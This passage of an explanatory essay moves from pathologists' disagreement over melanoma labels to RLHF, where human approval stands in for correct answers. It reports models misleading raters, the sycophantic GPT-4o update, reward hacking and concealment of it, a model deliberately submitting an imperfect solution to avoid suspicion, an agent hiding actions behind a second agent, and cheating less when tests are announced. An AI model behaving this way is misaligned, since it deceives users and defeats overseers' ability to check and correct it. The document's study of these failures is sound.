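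Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the answers. It can start by treating the majority vote as correct and counting how often each rater disagrees with it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probabilities for every case, uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. On the German panel, the method would probably have given less weight to an "invasive" verdict from the pathologist who reached it most often, whereas the researchers gave that pathologist the deciding vote.

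The multiplication in the formula is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true class is known. This means that if one pathologist wrongly calls a harmless mole melanoma, the others must be no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. That is unlikely here, because they all look at the same slide and learned similar criteria.

Suppose 10 of every 100 harmless moles look very like melanoma. Each of eight pathologists wrongly calls 90% of these lookalikes melanoma and gets the other 90 moles right, for an error rate of 9%. If their errors were independent, at least five of the eight would be wrong about only one mole in about 3,800. But because they struggle with the same moles, at least five would be wrong about nearly every lookalike, or about one mole in ten. The Dawid and Skene method would assign high probability to the same wrong labels, because it treats the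 pathologists' agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

Statisticians can relax the assumption, for example by giving each case its own level of difficulty, but the unseen class is still whatever best explains the pattern of answers. For melanoma, that is likely to be "looks like melanoma to a pathologist". Adding more pathologists makes their shared opinion easier to estimate, but gives no information about which lesions would have killed the patient.

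### Labels that keep the disagreement

Adamson and Welch proposed keeping the disagreement in the labels. A varied panel of pathologists would examine each biopsy, and the label would record whether they all called it cancer, all called it not cancer, or disagreed. A model could then learn to recognise borderline lesions. Patients with these lesions might choose less aggressive treatment, and researchers could study what happens to them.

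The proposal makes most sense if disagreement is a sign of lower risk. The German pathologists disagreed mostly about thin and non-invasive melanomas, which are much less likely to spread than thick ones. This is some indirect evidence for that, but it doesn't show that a disputed thin melanoma is safer than an undisputed one of the same thickness.

The middle category also grows with the size of the panel. If each pathologist has an independent 10% chance of dissenting on a given lesion, two pathologists will agree 82% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. A developer would have to keep the number of pathologists constant, or the same lesion could be labeled "cancer" in one dataset and "disputed" in another.

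Using the share of votes as the label avoids this cut-off. If five of eight pathologists say "melanoma", the label is 0.625, and the model learns to predict what share of pathologists would give that diagnosis. Developers can test this prediction, as they could with the proposed models of expert opinion about coma patients. But a patient could easily misread 0.625 as a 62.5% chance of having a dangerous cancer.

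Asking one pathologist how sure he or she is might be cheaper than convening a panel. Katz and colleagues collected such ratings on a scale from 1 (most confident) to 5. The average was 1.2 for the most harmless class of lesion and 1.8 for the class on which pathologists agreed least. The pathologists seem to have had some idea which cases were difficult, but the difference is small, and the researchers cite another study in which doctors' confidence barely changed with difficulty.

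### Following patients for years

None of these methods uses what later happened to the patient. Later events helped to identify missed heart attacks, and they can reveal some wrong labels here too. If a pathologist calls a mole harmless and melanoma from that mole later appears in the patient's lymph nodes, the label was wrong. Follow-up is much less informative when the pathologist calls a lesion melanoma. If the patient stays healthy after its removal, the lesion may have been harmless, or the operation may have cured the cancer.

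Elder's evidence is limited to melanomas without a "vertical growth phase", meaning that the cells below the skin's outer layer have not formed large clusters and are not dividing. In one group, all 161 patients with such melanomas survived for ten years. In another study, none of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin and shallow melanomas died of melanoma within seven years. Even so, the true death rate could be up to about 1.9% in the first group and 0.3% in the second.

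Elder regards the larger study as direct evidence of overdiagnosis and suggests the provisional name "melanocytic neoplasm of low malignant potential", which avoids the word "melanoma". The results are good evidence that these patients are very safe after surgery, which is a strong reason to give them a less frightening diagnosis. The results don't show that the patients would have been safe without surgery, and the case for that depends on the population trends.

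Researchers could use repeated whole-body photographs to see which unbiopsied moles remain unchanged for years and which ones doctors later remove as melanomas. This would improve the weak labels in datasets like ISIC's, although a melanoma found five years after a photograph may have developed since.

A few patients whom pathologists have diagnosed with melanoma in situ now have the lesion monitored instead of surgically removed. Greco and colleagues note that recent US guidelines accept this for some people, particularly those who are seriously ill or have a short life expectancy. Researchers could use these patients' records to learn how often an untreated lesion becomes invasive. But many of the patients will die of something else first, and the diagnostic biopsy may have removed part of the lesion.

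## Language models: human approval used as a measure of a good answer

According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the ratings that developers use to train and compare chatbots often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each judgement. Pathologists, by contrast, train for years before they label moles.

The true outcome, Y*, is whether an answer is correct and useful. The label is which of two answers a person preferred. The label may closely match Y* for a dinner recipe, but a person judging a long program or the answer to a legal question may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one that reads well.

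### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then to imitate good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, gets a score (the reward) for each one, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human preferences.

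People can't score millions of answers, so developers convert a smaller set of their preferences into a reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A rater sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the developer adjusts the model until its numbers make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula:

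P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing each. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% if it leads by one point and to 95% if it leads by three.

Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is correct. With plenty of data, the gap between two scores depends only on how the raters' votes split:

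r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

Suppose answer A is correct and answer B contains an error. Raters notice the error 60% of the time and then always choose A. Otherwise they choose at random, so A gets 80% of the votes and scores 1.39 points higher. If nobody can find the error in the time available, the votes split evenly and the two answers get the same score. If B also sounds more confident and 70% of raters choose it, B scores 0.85 points higher despite the error.

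The models in the earlier sections only predict a label, whereas a chatbot's training changes its answers to get better labels from raters. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 of 100 hard questions correctly, and raters approve all 50 correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 70%. If training replaces 20 errors that raters notice with 20 that they don't, approval rises to 90% but accuracy stays at 50%.

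The reward model's training data also has a selection gap, because raters have compared only answers that an earlier model or a person wrote. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate when the language model's training produces a new kind of answer.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's chatbots.

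The researchers chose tasks for which they could obtain Y*. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Three to five people had already worked out the correct answer without a time limit. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

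For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests.

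They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. These raters judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer was written before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
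|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the raters were wrong more often than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change there comes from how the model wrote its wrong answers.

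The result probably comes from using human approval as the label. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Lazy rating doesn't explain the result, since raters spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training.

After training, the reading model contradicted itself less, and the evidence it made up, including statistics, was more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code that raters struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed those tests. One passed every test the raters wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests and was easier to recognize as wrong.

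Three minutes is too short to read 3,700 words, so the reading task was very hard for the raters. The programming reward only simulated how raters check code. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to real chatbots because developers use that kind of preference data.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed to the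 problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But flattery can make people like an answer, so a trial that measures what users like will tend to count flattery as an improvement. The trial had much the same flaw as the reward, just as a held-out test on arrest records has the same flaw as the training data.

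Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had reacted well to it. It later called this the wrong decision and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan and regret it a year later, long after the rating has entered the data.

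### What automatic checks verify

Developers don't need human raters when a computer can check the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the resulting scores "verifiable rewards" and describes their use in mathematics, code and science. The choice of check determines whether these scores reflect the true outcome.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not mean what its author intended |
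| Comparison with a known answer | The final answer matches | The reasoning may be faulty, or the answer a guess |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | It may fail on every other input |
| Grading by another AI model | The answer satisfied that model | Anything the grading model can't detect |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. If Y* is whether a formal statement is a theorem, the label is the true outcome, unless the checker has a bug. The remaining risk is a mistake in translating the problem into formal language. If someone who wants a theorem about all even numbers accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof that shows nothing about even numbers.

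Unit tests are weaker evidence. Each one runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. A model asked to write a sorting program could pass three tests with a program that just returns three stored lists. More tests make this harder, and hiding them from the model makes it harder still, but no finite number of tests covers every possible input.

A known answer is a good label for a model's final answer but a poor one for the reasoning behind it. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, and training will reward whatever argument it gave with each correct guess.

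High scores on automatic checks also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### Models that pursue the score

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or interfered with the task set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they had not misunderstood what users wanted.

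The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this kind of cheating had attempted it. Models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often left it out.

A model that pursues a high score is hard to tell apart from one that pursues the task, because both behave the same way whenever the score rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. Two copies of a model were trained on different sets of invented documents. The first set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the second stated that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing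 the task. A model guided only by its developers' preferences should follow the leadership's preference in both cases.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

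These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the public model may have behaved differently. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But the comparison is unusually good evidence about motive, because the copies differed only in their training documents. The researchers put the grader's preferences in those documents because models told about them in a prompt sometimes recognised that they were being tested and answered accordingly.

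Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the ground-truth labels for a task, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Reward hacking does not appear in every model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tried to produce it by training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding tasks that had exploitable flaws. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Larger models may be better at finding the flaws.

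### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI and recently joined the company's board, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). He and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF is only a temporary fix, because it trains models to get high scores rather than to help people, and models are learning to game the scoring.

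Christiano's example was a safety test of an Anthropic model. To complete its assignment, the model posted malicious code on GitHub. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the model hid what it had done and had a second agent pose as an ordinary user to support its request.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Patel summarizes him as thinking that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Hinton's reason for doubting human supervision also applies to ratings. If a model is far more capable than its raters, they will miss more of its errors.

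The o3 experiment and the findings of METR and AISI support Christiano's account of how training can go wrong. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can also learn to satisfy raters without any sign that it is aware of doing so.

Recent models provide contrary evidence. OpenAI made several changes for GPT-6 Astra, including to how it grades answers during training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that the new model got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of reward hacking that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The tests cover 25 scenarios, including one in which an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases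 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot about reward hacking. But a low rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative. They also come from one of the few environments where Fable 5.2 cheated often. Its average cheating rate across the whole set was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model.

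I find the evidence convincing that training for scores can produce models that pursue scores. It doesn't establish Christiano's probabilities, which also depend on how soon AI will far surpass people and whether developers slow down. The falling rates of cheating are encouraging, but they measure how models behave during tests, and the true outcome here is what models would do when nobody can check.

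### Whether a model meant to deceive

A detector for deceptive models would help, but developers would need examples labelled "deceptive" and "honest" to test it. A false statement alone doesn't justify the "deceptive" label, because the model may be mistaken. To deceive, the model has to represent the truth in some way and aim to make someone believe otherwise, and nobody can observe either of these directly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but probably not sufficient on their own.

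One workaround is to train a model to misbehave, so that the researchers know its purpose. Earlier work trained a model to write flawed code whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A detector that used the model's internal activity identified the flawed programs with an AUC of 0.993. A similar detector did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their RLHF-trained programming model.

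That result has two possible explanations. The detector may have missed real deception because it looked different from the planted kind. Or the model may not have intended to deceive, and had only learned a style of programming that raters happened to accept. The researchers had labels for whether each program was wrong but none for intent, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### Labels written by language models

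Researchers also use language models to write labels in place of human readers. For example, a researcher who once read a few hundred job postings can now have a model classify a million by whether each one offers remote work.

*Who Is the Regression About?*, the study of remote job postings described in the first section, shows how such labels can pass the usual check and still mislead. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings and missed 55% of the remote jobs. A researcher who read a sample of the postings it had flagged as remote would have found few mistakes, because it rarely called an on-site job remote.

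It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. In the resulting analysis, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar on-site jobs, but the corrected figure was about 15%. Labelling more postings would have made the 9% estimate look more precise without correcting it.

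The study's remedy resembles the random tax audits. Readers check a random sample of postings from both the flagged and unflagged groups, and the researcher uses the differences they find to correct the estimate. The readers spend most of their effort on the unflagged group, where missed jobs are rare. They must not see the salaries, which may influence how they classify a job.

Reliable human labels are sometimes too expensive or difficult to obtain. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose instead using three or more imperfect labels for each document, for example from different language models. Two labels are not enough because they leave more unknowns than the data can determine. For a yes-or-no question, the unknowns are the true share of "yes" cases and two error rates for each model. With two models there are five unknowns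 but only three independent frequencies, because the models' answers can combine in only four ways. With three models there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, so the analyst can solve for the error rates if the models are accurate enough. With four models there are nine unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, and the extra frequencies allow a partial test of the assumptions.

The Dawid and Skene model uses the same logic but doesn't account for mistakes that raters share. Egami and Shin account for some of these by using recorded features of each text, such as its length or a numerical summary of its content. Several models can then all struggle with long documents without distorting the estimate. Shared errors that the features don't capture, such as every model mistaking sarcastic reviews for praise, are still a problem, as they were with the pathologists. Egami and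 Shin recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts to make shared mistakes less likely. If the analyst has some reliable human labels, they can be combined with the models' labels.
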